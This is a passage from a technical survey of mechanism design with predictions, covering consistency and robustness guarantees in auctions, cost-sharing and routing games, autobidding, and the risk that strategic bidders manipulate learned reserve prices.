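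All these results require owners to arrive in random order. Suppose buying from any one owner would use up the whole budget, and only one owner's item is worth much. If an opponent can choose when that owner arrives, no mechanism with this kind of forecast has both bounded consistency and bounded robustness.

The forecast mainly makes up for not knowing who will arrive later. Amanatidis and colleagues prove that if all the owners are present from the start, no universally truthful mechanism with bounded robustness has a consistency better than 2. When owners' values add up, a mechanism without a forecast already achieves that ratio.

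### Giving an item to the right person without a burden

Goldner and colleagues study a planner who screens people with paperwork or waiting times. In one version of their problem, people arrive one at a time, and the planner receives only a yes or a no from each. They ask whether a deterministic mechanism can use a forecast of who values the item most, and they measure consistency against the highest value anyone places on the item.

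Robustness is measured against the best *lottery*, in which the planner sets a burden and draws a winner at random from those who would accept it. Suppose four people value an item at 100, 60, 50 and 10. A burden of 60 attracts only the first person, who gains 40. A burden of 10 attracts the first three, and their average gain of 60 is the highest any such lottery can achieve.

When people arrive in random order, the planner can run such a lottery by giving the item to the first person who accepts the burden. The mechanism without advice uses this fact. With 100 people, it has these phases:

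1. Watch the first 18 people.
2. Offer the item to the next 32 at a burden equal to the highest value seen in the first phase.
3. Offer it to the last 50 at the burden that would have been best for a lottery among the first 50.

The second phase works well when one person values the item far more than anyone else, and the third works well when many people have similar values. Together they guarantee at least 1/(625e), or about 1/1,700, of the best lottery's average gain. Goldner and colleagues did not try to optimize this constant.

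They add the forecast by giving the item, free of any burden, to the flagged person if she arrives during a set window. She can't gain by lying, because her report plays no part in the decision. The window can be at the start of the watching phase or at the start of the second phase:

- **While watching.** If the window covers a fraction γ of all arrivals, consistency is γ, and the planner keeps a fraction 1 − 2eγ of the robustness guarantee. The loss is larger than γ because the proof relies on cases where the second-highest person arrives in the watching phase. If the forecast wrongly flags her, she must also arrive outside the window.
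- **While offering.** If the window covers a fraction α of all arrivals, consistency is ln(1 + 2eα)/(2e), and the planner keeps a fraction 1 − α of the robustness guarantee. Consistency is below α because someone else may accept the burden before the flagged person arrives.

The next table compares the two with a coin toss between following the forecast completely and ignoring it.

| Consistency | Robustness kept, window while watching | Robustness kept, window while offering | Robustness kept, coin toss |
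|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 73% | 94% | 95% |
| 0.10 | 46% | 87% | 90% |
| 0.15 | 18% | 77% | 85% |

The second window is clearly better than the first, but neither does better than the coin toss. These comparisons use lower bounds, so the true differences may be smaller. Goldner and colleagues prefer deterministic mechanisms because consumers tend to dislike randomization, although the result still depends on a random order of arrival.

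In the Three-Phase auction, a seller whose forecast is too high offers the item at that price, is turned down and still has the item to sell. Here, if the planner follows a wrong forecast, she gives the item away and can't take it back. To check the forecast first, she would have to watch people without serving them, or impose burdens that reduce the gain she wants to maximize. Goldner and colleagues conjecture that forecasts of everyone's value would not help, because a mechanism could test them only in similar ways. No one yet knows whether such forecasts could let a deterministic mechanism beat the coin toss.

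## When agents play an equilibrium instead of reporting truthfully

All the mechanisms so far have a central rule that turns reports or decisions into an outcome. Road traffic has no such rule. Drivers choose their own routes, and a city can only adjust tolls and signals. Nobody reports a type, so the designer can't aim for truthful reports. Instead, she accepts that everyone will do what suits them best and sets local rules that steer those choices towards a good result. A forecast can help her choose the rules, but rules based on a wrong forecast can lead to a worse result than people would have reached on their own.

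### Nash equilibrium and the price of anarchy

Suppose two users need to reach the same place, and each can use link A or link B. Link A costs 10 to run and link B costs 19, however many people use them, and the users of a link split its cost equally. If both use A, each pays 5. If both use B, each pays 9.50, and neither wants to leave, because a user who moved to A alone would pay 10.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no one can gain by changing only their own choice. Here, it is an equilibrium for both users to choose A, and also for both to choose B. The *price of anarchy* is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, which here is 19/10 = 1.9. If n users split the cost equally and link B costs just under 10n, the price of anarchy is almost n.

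A different local rule removes the bad equilibrium. The designer ranks the users and charges each one only for the cost she adds to her link, given the higher-ranked users who also chose it. The top-ranked user then pays the full cost of her link, so she chooses A, and the other user joins her for free.

*Improved Price of Anarchy via Predictions* (Gkatzelis, Kollias and colleagues, 2022) adds forecasts to such rules. The rule for each link can depend on the network, all the cost functions, the forecast and the users on that link, but not on how many people use the other links. Here, consistency is the price of anarchy when the forecast is right, and robustness is the price of anarchy when it is arbitrarily wrong.

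### Choosing machines: a forecast of the number of users

In a scheduling game, users pick their own machines, whereas in truthful scheduling a centre assigns the jobs. A machine's cost may rise in any way with its number of users. Without information about the total number of users n, no cost-sharing rule has a price of anarchy better than order √n, and the best known guarantee is of order n.

A designer who fully trusted a forecast of ten users could compute the best assignment for ten and impose a huge penalty on anyone who exceeded a machine's planned number of users. Suppose machine A costs 1 for up to nine users and 10,000 for ten, while machine B always costs 100. The best plan for ten users puts everyone on B, so the designer penalizes any use of A. If only nine users come, they together pay 100 for B instead of the 1 that A would have cost.

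Gkatzelis and colleagues instead plan with an online algorithm, which places users one at a time without knowing how many will follow. It puts the first nine users on A and the tenth on B, for a total of 101. This is slightly worse than the best plan for ten, but it leaves room on A if only nine come. The algorithm's total is always within a factor of 4 of the lowest possible.

The rule then charges users by rank and adds a penalty, slightly larger than the cost of the whole plan, for each user beyond the planned number on a machine. If the forecast is right and one machine has too many users, another has a free place. A penalized user could move there and pay less, so no equilibrium exceeds the plan, and the price of anarchy is at most 4. If the forecast is wrong by δ users, at most δ of them depart from the plan, and each pays no more than the planning algorithm's total cost for the actual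 number of users. This gives a price of anarchy of at most

min{4(δ + 1), 4n}.

Penalties count toward the total cost. If the forecast is one user and nine come, all nine still choose A, but eight of them pay a penalty of about 1, which raises the total cost from 1 to about 9. Penalties are still useful, because a rule that collects exactly the cost of each machine cannot have a price of anarchy better than order log n, even if its designer knows all the users.

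The bound depends on how many users the forecast is off by, not on the percentage error. A 1% error gives a bound of 44 for 1,000 users and 404 for 10,000, so the guarantee is much weaker for large systems.

### Building a network: a forecast of locations

In a *multicast* game, every user wants a connection to the same source, and each link has a fixed cost. Suppose a broadband exchange stands at one corner of a square block, and a cable along each side costs 1. The far home is at the opposite corner, and the near home is at a corner next to the exchange. If the far home ranks first, its owner pays 2 whichever way her cable runs around the block. She may choose the route that misses the near home, whose owner then pays 1 for a separate cable, bringing the total to 3. If the near home ranks first, its owner pays 1, the far home's owner pays 1 to extend the cable, and the total is 2.

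With many homes and an unlucky ranking, the price of anarchy can reach order log n. Gkatzelis and colleagues use a forecast of the homes' locations to find a better ranking. They compute the cheapest tree of direct connections between the exchange and the predicted homes, walk around it, and rank the predicted homes in the order the walk first reaches them. Each actual home takes the rank of the nearest predicted one. The highest-ranked user of each link pays its full cost, so each owner only needs to pay for a connection to the home ranked just before hers, which is usually close.

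Let D be the total distance between actual and predicted homes, and OPT the cost of the cheapest network. When the forecast has the right number of homes, the price of anarchy is at most

min{4 + 6D/OPT, log n}.

The 4 is the product of two factors of 2, since the walk uses each connection in the tree twice and the tree can cost twice as much as a network with extra junctions. For 1,000 homes, log n is about 10, so the forecast improves the bound only if D is less than the cost of the cheapest network. If the forecast also omits some homes or includes nonexistent ones, the bound gains a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of such errors, so a few homes in completely unexpected places raise it only slightly.

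The price of anarchy stays within log n however bad the forecast is, because that bound holds for every ranking. The designer therefore risks little by using the forecast here, though she can risk a lot by using one in road traffic.

### Routing traffic: a forecast that can make things worse

*Improving the Price of Anarchy via Predictions in Parallel-Link Networks* (Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues, 2025) studies drivers who choose between parallel roads. Suppose road 1 takes x minutes when x thousand cars use it, and road 2 takes x + 16 minutes. If 10,000 cars come, total travel time is lowest when 9,000 use road 1, which takes 9 minutes, and 1,000 use road 2, which takes 17. Without intervention, the drivers on road 2 would switch to road 1.

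The MinCharge mechanism uses a forecast of total traffic to prevent this. If the forecast is 10,000 cars, it raises the cost of road 1 to the equivalent of 17 minutes, for instance with a toll, as soon as more than 9,000 cars use it. Drivers on road 2 then gain nothing by switching, and nobody pays the toll. The table gives total costs in thousands of car-minutes, including tolls. The last column is for a variant that tolerates a forecast error of 1,000 cars.

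| Actual cars | Best possible | No intervention | MinCharge | Error-tolerant version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 80.5 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| 10,000 | 98 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| 10,100 | 99.8 | 102 | 171.7 | 99.8 |
| 11,000 | 116.5 | 121 | 187 | 117 |
| 11,100 | 118.4 | 123.2 | 188.7 | 199.8 |

When 100 extra cars arrive, road 2 would take longer than 17 minutes if they all used it, so some drivers take road 1 and trigger the toll for everyone on it. Every trip then costs about 17 minutes. An underestimate of 1% creates an equilibrium far worse than no intervention, while an overestimate does no harm.

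Any mechanism with perfect consistency has this problem. If the cost of road 1 stayed below 17 minutes just above the planned traffic, drivers would leave road 2 even when the forecast was right. Christodoulou and colleagues prove that MinCharge has a robustness of 2 when travel times rise linearly with traffic, and that no mechanism with perfect consistency can do better. Its robustness is at most 2 because every road used in the best plan takes at least half as long as the slowest one, so raising them all to the slowest time at most doubles the cost. Without any mechanism, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3.

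The forecast helps more on other roads. If road 2 always takes 10 minutes, 10,000 drivers left alone all choose road 1, for a total travel time of 100,000 driver-minutes. MinCharge splits them equally between the roads and reduces the total to 75,000. If more drivers arrive than forecast, the extra ones take road 2, so an underestimate does no harm.

The error-tolerant version sets a higher toll, equivalent to 18 minutes in the example, so that up to 1,000 extra cars stay on road 2. This delays the jump but doesn't prevent it, and it can make the worst case more severe. If an extra car slows road 2 five times as much as it would slow road 1, the robustness can rise to 6.

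### Automated bidders

Many advertisers no longer choose their own bids. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024) describes how an advertiser instead gives an automated agent a goal and constraints, typically to win as much value as possible within a budget or while earning a target return on spending. The agent then uses predictions of how the ad would perform to set a bid for each advertising slot.

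Such an agent does not try to save money, and this can produce inefficient equilibria. Suppose each advertiser's spending may not exceed the total value it wins, and winners pay their bids. Advertiser 1 values slot A at 100 and slot B at 1. Advertiser 2 values only B, at 100. Advertiser 1 wins A for almost nothing because nobody else wants it, and can then bid nearly 101 for B. Advertiser 2 can bid at most 100, so advertiser 1 wins both slots. The total value is 101, but it would be 200 if advertiser 2 won B.

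If the platform predicts the advertisers' values, it can set each advertiser's reserve price at 90% of its predicted value. Advertiser 1 now pays at least 90 for A and has at most 11 left to bid for B. Advertiser 2 wins B for 90, and total value rises to 200. The reserves raise both revenue and efficiency here, whereas a reserve for a single ordinary bidder can raise only revenue. If the platform overestimates advertiser 1's value and sets a reserve of 110 for A, advertiser 1 can't meet its return target and A stays unsold.

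The platform can also *boost* each advertiser's bid by adding its predicted value before ranking the bids. If advertiser 2 bids 10 for B, its score is 110. Advertiser 1 can score at most 102, even if it spends everything it can on B.

Deng, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World*, measure the price of anarchy as a fraction of the best total value, so higher is better. Without advice, it is ½ if all bidders are automated and about 0.457 if some are ordinary bidders. When advice is used to set reserve prices, it rises smoothly to 1 as the advice becomes more accurate. If all bidders are automated and each bidder's reserve is between γ times their value and their full value, the guarantee is 1/(2 − γ), or about 0.91 for γ = 0.9.

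A higher total can still leave some advertisers worse off. In the example, advertiser 1 loses slot B. Jaillet, Liang and Mirrokni point out this problem in *Individual Welfare Guarantees in the Autobidding World with Machine-learned Advice* (2022), so they study how reserves based on predictions can protect each advertiser separately.

Guarantees about equilibria also matter less if bidders never reach one. *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023) notes that finding an equilibrium is computationally hard even in second-price auctions where bidders have only budget constraints. The paper therefore gives a bidding algorithm for agents with budgets and return targets. When all the agents use it, the expected total value, limited by what advertisers can pay, is at least half the best possible, even if their bids never converge to an equilibrium.

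*Multi-Platform Autobidding with and without Predictions* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the forecast to an advertiser instead. The advertiser chooses one of n bid levels on each of m platforms, subject to a budget and a return target. It can learn what a bid level would cost and win only by trying it, and extra value on a platform gets more expensive as it buys more there. Without a forecast, the paper's algorithm finds the best combination of bid levels in O(m log(mn) log n) trials. Given a forecast of that combination with error η, it needs O(m log(mη) log η) trials. This falls to O(m) when the forecast is correct and is never more than a constant factor above the bound without a forecast.

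Ignoring constant factors, these formulas give about 1,300 trials for 10 platforms and 1,000 bid levels without a forecast, 190 with a forecast error of 8, and 10 with a correct forecast. Aggarwal and colleagues count one advertiser's trials, so their bound is not a price of anarchy. In their model, the advertiser can safely test the forecast because its trials don't change the platforms' costs and values.

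### Players with forecasts of their own

In *Equilibria in multiagent online problems with predictions* (2024), Istrate, Bonchiş and Bogdan study players who each hold forecasts. Suppose two firms need the same software. Each can rent it for 1 a day, or together they can buy a group licence for 10 and use it free from then on. Each day, either firm may pledge money towards the licence. If the pledges fall short of 10, they lapse and both firms rent for the day.

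Neither firm knows how long it will need the software, so each tries to minimize its *competitive ratio*, the worst-case ratio of its cost to what it would have paid with perfect foresight. In a *competitive-ratio equilibrium*, each firm's plan minimizes its own ratio, given the other's plan. A firm may have two forecasts, one of how long it will need the software and one of what the other firm will pledge.

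| Forecast of own needs | Forecast of other's pledges | Best competitive ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Useless | Useless | 11 |
| Perfect | Useless | 11 |
| Useless | Perfect | Depends on the pledges |
| Perfect | Perfect | 1 |

A single skier with a fixed purchase price of 10 can guarantee a ratio of 1.9 without any forecast. The ratio of 11 arises because the other firm is unpredictable. That firm might pledge 9 on the first day and nothing afterwards. A firm that rents on the first day and buys the licence alone on the second then pays 11, when pledging 1 on the first day would have been enough.

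Even perfect forecasts of each other's pledges don't lead the firms to a good equilibrium. If neither firm can predict its own needs, the conditions that Istrate and colleagues derive allow an equilibrium in which both pledge 5 on the same day, anywhere from day 4 to day 15. If both need the software for a long time, each pays 8 in total when they buy on day 4 and 19 when they buy on day 15. Buying on day 1 would cost each only 5, but it isn't an equilibrium because each firm prefers to wait in case it needs the software for a single day, when it would pay 1 by waiting instead of 5.

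Each firm must also decide how far to trust the forecast of its own needs. Istrate and colleagues give each firm a parameter λ like the one in the ski-rental rule described earlier, where a smaller value means more trust. In an *equilibrium with predictions*, each player therefore sets the consistency and robustness it wants, and its plan must achieve them against the others' plans. The plan doesn't have to be the one with the lowest single ratio.

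This analysis assumes that everyone predicts the others' pledges perfectly, so one firm's mistake about its own needs cannot surprise the other. Istrate and colleagues compare such players to those in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone has already acted on a correct prediction of the player's choice. They assume that a player who considers changing her pledge treats the others' pledges as fixed, and they note that other decision theories might give different answers.

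How to measure the error in partly wrong forecasts of other players remains an open question. *On multiagent online problems with predictions* (2025) warns that such errors could disrupt cooperation. For instance, if both firms plan to pledge 5 on day 4 but one wrongly expects to stop needing the software on day 3, that firm may pledge nothing. The other firm's pledge then lapses, and both keep renting.

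## Where the advice comes from and whether agents can influence it

In nearly every mechanism so far, the prediction comes from outside. For scheduling, Chan and colleagues explicitly assume that an external source supplies a public prediction before anyone reports, and that the agents do not control it. But sellers mostly predict what people will pay from those same people's past bids. Bidders who know this can also use their current bids to influence later prices.

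### A bid that becomes a forecast

Suppose a bidder values an item at 10 in each of two rounds, and her only rival bids 2 both times. The seller runs a second-price auction in round 1 and uses her bid as a forecast of her value. To allow for errors, the seller divides that bid by 1.25 and sets the result as the bidder's reserve price in round 2.

| First bid | Gain in round 1 | Reserve in round 2 | Gain in round 2 | Total gain | Seller's revenue |
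|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (honest) | 8 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.40 | 7.60 | 15.60 | 4.40 |
| 2.50 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

Although each round is truthful on its own, the sequence is not, because her first bid changes the price she faces in the second. The seller would have earned 4 without a reserve, so the bidder's lie removes almost all the revenue the forecast was supposed to add.

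The lie can also give the item to a bidder who values it less. Suppose the rival bids 9 in round 1 and 2 in round 2. An honest bidder gains 1 in the first round and 2 in the second, for a total of 3. If she instead bids 2.50 in round 1, she loses that round to her rival, then buys in round 2 for 2 and gains 8.

A robustness guarantee for round 2 holds even if a bidder has planted the forecast, but it doesn't cover the damage in round 1, where the bids are no longer honest. The consistency guarantee is of little use, because the bidder has a good reason to make the forecast wrong. Zhao and colleagues note that prediction error can then become part of the equilibrium instead of a fixed quantity.

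Computing a bidder's reserve from her rival's first bid instead of her own removes her reason to underbid but can give her a reason to overbid. Suppose her value is 2.40 and the rival again bids 2. If she bids honestly, the rival's reserve is 1.92, he stays in the second auction, and she gains 0.40 in each round. If she bids 3 in the first auction, his reserve rises to 2.40, which excludes him from the second. She then pays only her own reserve of 1.60 in the second auction and gains 1.20 in total instead of 0.80.

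### Remedies in repeated auctions

Economists and computer scientists studied this problem before the work on consistency and robustness began. In *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2014) prove that a seller who knows the distribution of values should keep the reserve price constant if the distribution meets a standard regularity condition. Past bids are useful only if the seller is unsure of the distribution. For that case, they give a rule that sets the reserve using past bids, leaves bidders little to gain from lying, and can earn the seller much more than the best constant reserve.

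Huang, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders*, show how badly a naive method of learning prices from past bids can fail. A seller offers one item a day to a bidder with a value between 0 and 1. The price is 0.5 on the first day, and on each later day the seller sets the price that would have earned the most from the earlier bids. If the bidder plans to return, she bids very low when the price is above her value and otherwise bids just enough to buy. As a result, the price may fall close to 0.

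If the same patient bidder comes every day, no algorithm can bring the average daily loss relative to the best fixed price towards zero. Huang and colleagues take this result from earlier work by Kareem Amin and others, so they assume either that each bidder appears on only a small share of the days or that bidders care sufficiently less about later gains than immediate ones.

The algorithm makes large lies costly and limits what any lie can achieve. To make lies costly, the seller occasionally draws the price at random, and bidders must bid before they see it. Suppose this happens with probability 1% and the random price is uniform between 0 and 1. A bidder with value 0.9 who bids 0.3 loses 0.0018 on average because she misses some profitable purchases. Bidding 0.85 costs her less than a hundredth of that. Small lies may still be worthwhile, but they distort the data less.

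The seller adds random noise when computing prices from past bids to limit the effect of a lie. The technique comes from differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can change a published result. The proof has to bound a bid's indirect effects as well as its direct effect on the next price, because that price may change what later bidders do, and their bids feed into further prices.

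The average daily loss falls below α after on the order of 1/α⁴ days, ignoring logarithms and a factor for the bidders' patience or attendance, so halving the loss takes about 16 times as many days. Huang and colleagues settle for bids close to the true values because they think existing techniques can't achieve exact truthfulness when a mechanism learns from repeated auctions.

Delaying the use of the data is simpler. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling* (Deng, Lavi and colleagues, 2020) studies a seller who first runs second-price auctions without a reserve, then uses all those bids to set one reserve for the remaining auctions. The second phase is truthful because bids in it cannot change the reserve. Only the first phase needs protection from strategic bidding, and each bidder there supplies a small part of the data.

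Suppose the seller has 1,000 bids, 600 at 10 and 400 at 5, and breaks ties in favour of the lower price. A price of 10 would have earned 6,000 and a price of 5 would have earned 5,000, so the seller picks 10. A bidder would have to lower 100 of the high bids to 5 to change this. But if 501 bids were at 10 and 499 at 5, lowering a single high bid to 5 would halve the price. A bidder's influence can therefore be large in unlucky cases, so the guarantee has to be an average over other bidders' values.

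For N bids from a distribution with a monotone hazard rate, Deng and colleagues prove that a person or group controlling m of them can lower the price by an average fraction of at most order m(log N)³/√N. Influence therefore vanishes in large markets, but the bound is weak at ordinary sizes. With m = 1, a constant of 1 and natural logarithms, it drops below 100% only at about 25 million bids. The length of the first phase is also a compromise, because bidders lose little by lying in a short one, while a long one delays the revenue from the reserve.

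These remedies do little against a bidder who supplies most of the data about herself. *Thresholding at the monopoly price* (2018) describes a strategy for such a bidder. Suppose her values are spread evenly between 0 and 100. If she bids honestly, the seller learns to charge 50, she buys half the time, and she gains 12.50 on average. She can instead exaggerate her values below 50, bidding 25 when her value is 0 and about 42 when it is 40. If she exaggerates by the right amounts, every price from 25 to 50 appears to earn the seller 25 on average, and a slight further adjustment makes 25 appear the best price. She then buys every time at 25 and gains 25 on average.

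The seller loses almost nothing in this example, because the bidder makes up for the lower price by buying more often. But according to *Thresholding at the monopoly price*, if all bidders use such strategies, they can reach an equilibrium where they recover everything the reserve prices had cost them.

### Advisers with a stake in the outcome

An agent may also supply the advice directly. If one resident makes the forecast for the library under MinMaxP, she can predict her own home and get the library there, because her forecast counts as n − 1 phantom votes. Everyone still reports truthfully, and the longest trip is still at most twice the optimum.

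An outside adviser can have interests too. In the earlier sale of 100 identical units, a good recommendation raised total value but reduced the seller's revenue to zero. An adviser working for the bidders would make that recommendation, and one paid a share of the revenue would withhold it. Christodoulou and colleagues make no assumption about the quality of a recommendation, so their worst-case guarantee holds whatever the adviser's motives. They don't model those motives, and most other work on mechanisms with predictions also treats the adviser as a fixed source.

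In the closest work, *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025), a principal gives a group of agents a series of prediction tasks and looks for the lowest payments that keep their reports truthful. These agents care only about their current payment, whereas the resident with the forecast cares about where the library goes. Payments to her would have to outweigh that interest, which the principal may not know.

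Even a disinterested forecaster can affect behaviour by publishing a forecast. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2024) studies people who must contribute to a common goal and who trust forecasts that have been accurate before. If the forecast is that too few will contribute, people who believe it may decide not to contribute, and the forecast comes true. The paper finds that searching for stable, accurate predictions can lead with high probability to the lowest possible welfare. A truthful mechanism avoids this problem because honesty is best whatever an agent expects of the others. The cost-sharing and traffic rules in the previous section lack this protection because they rely on people responding to each other.

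### Learning a forecast from past markets

Even when participants don't manipulate the data, the designer needs enough of it. In *Revenue Optimization with Approximate Bid Predictions*, Muñoz Medina and Vassilvitskii assume bids between 0 and 1 and a predictor with a mean squared error of η². With plenty of data, the average revenue from their grouped reserve prices falls short of the average bid B by at most about (12Bη²)^(1/3). If the average bid is 0.5, this guarantees about 83% of it when η is 0.01 and 22% when η is 0.1.

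They tested the method on recorded bids from AdExchange, an advertising market, using 100,000 auctions for each of four publisher-advertiser pairs. Average revenue was up to 30% higher than under the best earlier learning method. Both the theory and the test treat the bids as fixed, so neither accounts for advertisers who change their bids when the reserve prices change.

Prasad and colleagues ask how many past markets a seller needs to learn one price for an item with unlimited copies. The answer depends on the *pseudo-dimension* of the set of prices, which measures how easily the seller could find a price that fits past markets by accident. It is the largest number of markets that can each be given a revenue target so that, for every possible pattern of targets met and missed, some price produces that pattern.

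With n buyers, revenue from one market rises linearly with the price, drops when a buyer is lost, and then rises again. Revenue can therefore cross its target at most 2n times. With m markets, the pattern of which markets meet their targets can change at most 2nm times, which allows at most 2nm + 1 patterns. All 2ᵐ patterns must occur, so m cannot be much larger than log n. This argument gives a pseudo-dimension of at most 14 for 1,000 buyers and at most 25 for a million. Prasad and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order log n, which gives 8 and 18 respectively.

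If values lie between 0 and H, the seller needs a number of past markets of order

(log n + log(1/δ)) / ε²

to find a price whose average revenue is within εnH of the best shared price, with probability at least 1 − δ. The permitted loss is εH per buyer. If H is 100 and the seller will accept a loss of 1 per buyer, ε is 0.01 and 1/ε² is 10,000, so precision affects the sample size far more than the number of buyers does.

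This price is good on average, but it may be wrong for a particular market. Suppose all ten buyers value a copy at 10 in half the markets and at 1 in the other half. The best shared price is 10, which earns 50 on average but nothing in half the markets. A seller who could tell the markets apart would earn 55 on average. Prasad and colleagues extend their result to pricing rules that use public information about each market, though finding the best such rule can be computationally hard.

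The result assumes that past markets are independent draws from one distribution and that the seller knows the true values in each. A seller who only posted a price in a past market knows who bought, but not what each buyer's value was. Prasad and colleagues also require all the data to predate the current bids, so that no buyer's current bid affects her price. That is enough for buyers who come once, but a returning buyer's earlier bids may be in the data, as in the two-round example, where the bidder made her first bid before the second auction began.

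### Known distributions and random errors

A Bayesian seller knows the distribution of values and needs no forecast. For a buyer whose value is uniform between 0 and 100, the monopoly price of 50 earns 25 on average, the most that any mechanism can earn without further information. But this result depends on having the right distribution.

Lobel and colleagues add a signal about the individual buyer. The signal is an unrelated draw with probability γ and is otherwise accurate, perhaps with some measurement noise. The seller knows γ and the size of the noise, and discloses the signal.

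Without noise, and for a broad class of distributions, the seller does best by ignoring low signals, charging the signal itself for intermediate ones, and capping the price for high ones. For some distributions, the seller should follow the very highest signals again. For example, if the distribution is uniform and 80% of signals are wrong, the seller charges 50 when the signal is below 25, the signal itself from there up to 62.50, and 62.50 for anything higher. The seller ignores low signals because following even a correct one would bring in little revenue. The next table gives average revenues for this distribution.

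| Share of wrong signals | Ignore the signal | Always charge the signal | Best price rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 33.3 | 34.2 |
| 80% | 25 | 23.3 | 27.0 |

The best rule is as sensitive to small errors as the mechanisms on the worst-case frontiers. With even slight noise, an otherwise informative signal exceeds the buyer's value half the time, and the buyer refuses to pay that price. If 20% of signals are unrelated draws, adding this noise to the rest cuts revenue from 43.5 to about 23.5, less than the seller would earn by ignoring the signal. Lobel and colleagues subtract a margin of σ√(2 ln(b/σ)) whenever the rule follows the signal, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and b is the highest possible value. If σ is 1 and b is 100, the margin is about 3 and revenue recovers to about 41. The seller can calculate this margin from the known noise,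 whereas in the worst-case models the seller had to guess how much error to tolerate.

A seller who doesn't know γ can choose prices that minimize the largest possible *regret*, the revenue lost compared with a seller who knows γ. For the uniform distribution without noise, the price is 50 for signals up to about 13 and equals the signal from there to 50. Above 50, the price rises more slowly than the signal, reaching 87 for a signal of 100.

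In the hidden-signal model of Tang and colleagues, only the buyer knows whether the signal is accurate, and the seller doesn't know γ. They prove that for a required consistency C, the best robustness is the minimum over β > 0 of

(1 + β) − C(β + β²) ln(1 + 1/β).

The alternative in the table is to toss a coin between charging the signal and charging the monopoly price.

| Consistency | Best robustness with a hidden signal | Robustness of the coin toss |
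|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

The limit arises because the buyer can lie about whether the signal is accurate. To earn a share C of the value when the signal is accurate, the seller can leave the buyer at most a share 1 − C. The buyer must not be able to get more than that by claiming the signal is wrong, which restricts the terms the seller can offer when it really is wrong.

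In this model, the buyer doesn't choose how reliable the signal is. Real shoppers have some choice, since they can refuse tracking or browse anonymously. They also have a reason to do so, because at perfect consistency a buyer gains nothing when the seller's signal is accurate. In the earlier sealed-envelope sale, a buyer with value 80 would gain 30 on average by making the seller's signal worthless. If many buyers realized this, accurate signals would become rare.

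### What the designer must know, and the evidence from real markets

| Approach | What the designer needs | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with consistency and robustness | A forecast that agents can't influence, and a decision on how far to trust it | Every instance, with a stronger guarantee when the forecast is right |
| Price learned from past markets | Honest values from many similar markets | Average revenue, compared with the best shared price |
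| Bayesian design | The distribution of values | Average revenue under that distribution |
| Lobel and colleagues | The distribution and, in the main model, the error rate and noise | Average revenue under that distribution and error model |
| Tang and colleagues | The distribution, and a buyer who knows whether the signal is accurate | A share of the value if the signal is accurate, and of the best average revenue if it is an unrelated draw |

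Real markets have used learned reserves for years. *Learning Theory and Algorithms for Revenue Optimization in Second-Price Auctions with Reserve* (2013) reports that advertising exchanges suggested reserves to publishers using a method very similar to picking the best price for past bids. Prasad and colleagues cite a large field experiment by Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz on Yahoo's search advertising, in which reserves based on bidder data and auction theory raised revenue substantially. This is good evidence that data on bidders can improve prices, but it does not test mechanisms that also have a worst-case guarantee.

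The experiments with those mechanisms have mostly left out strategic behaviour. The scheduling tests used artificial forecast errors and assumed honest reports. Christodoulou and colleagues tested their facility mechanism on real locations, including earthquake sites, which involve no strategic participants. A convincing field test would have to run long enough for participants to notice how their reports affect later forecasts and respond.
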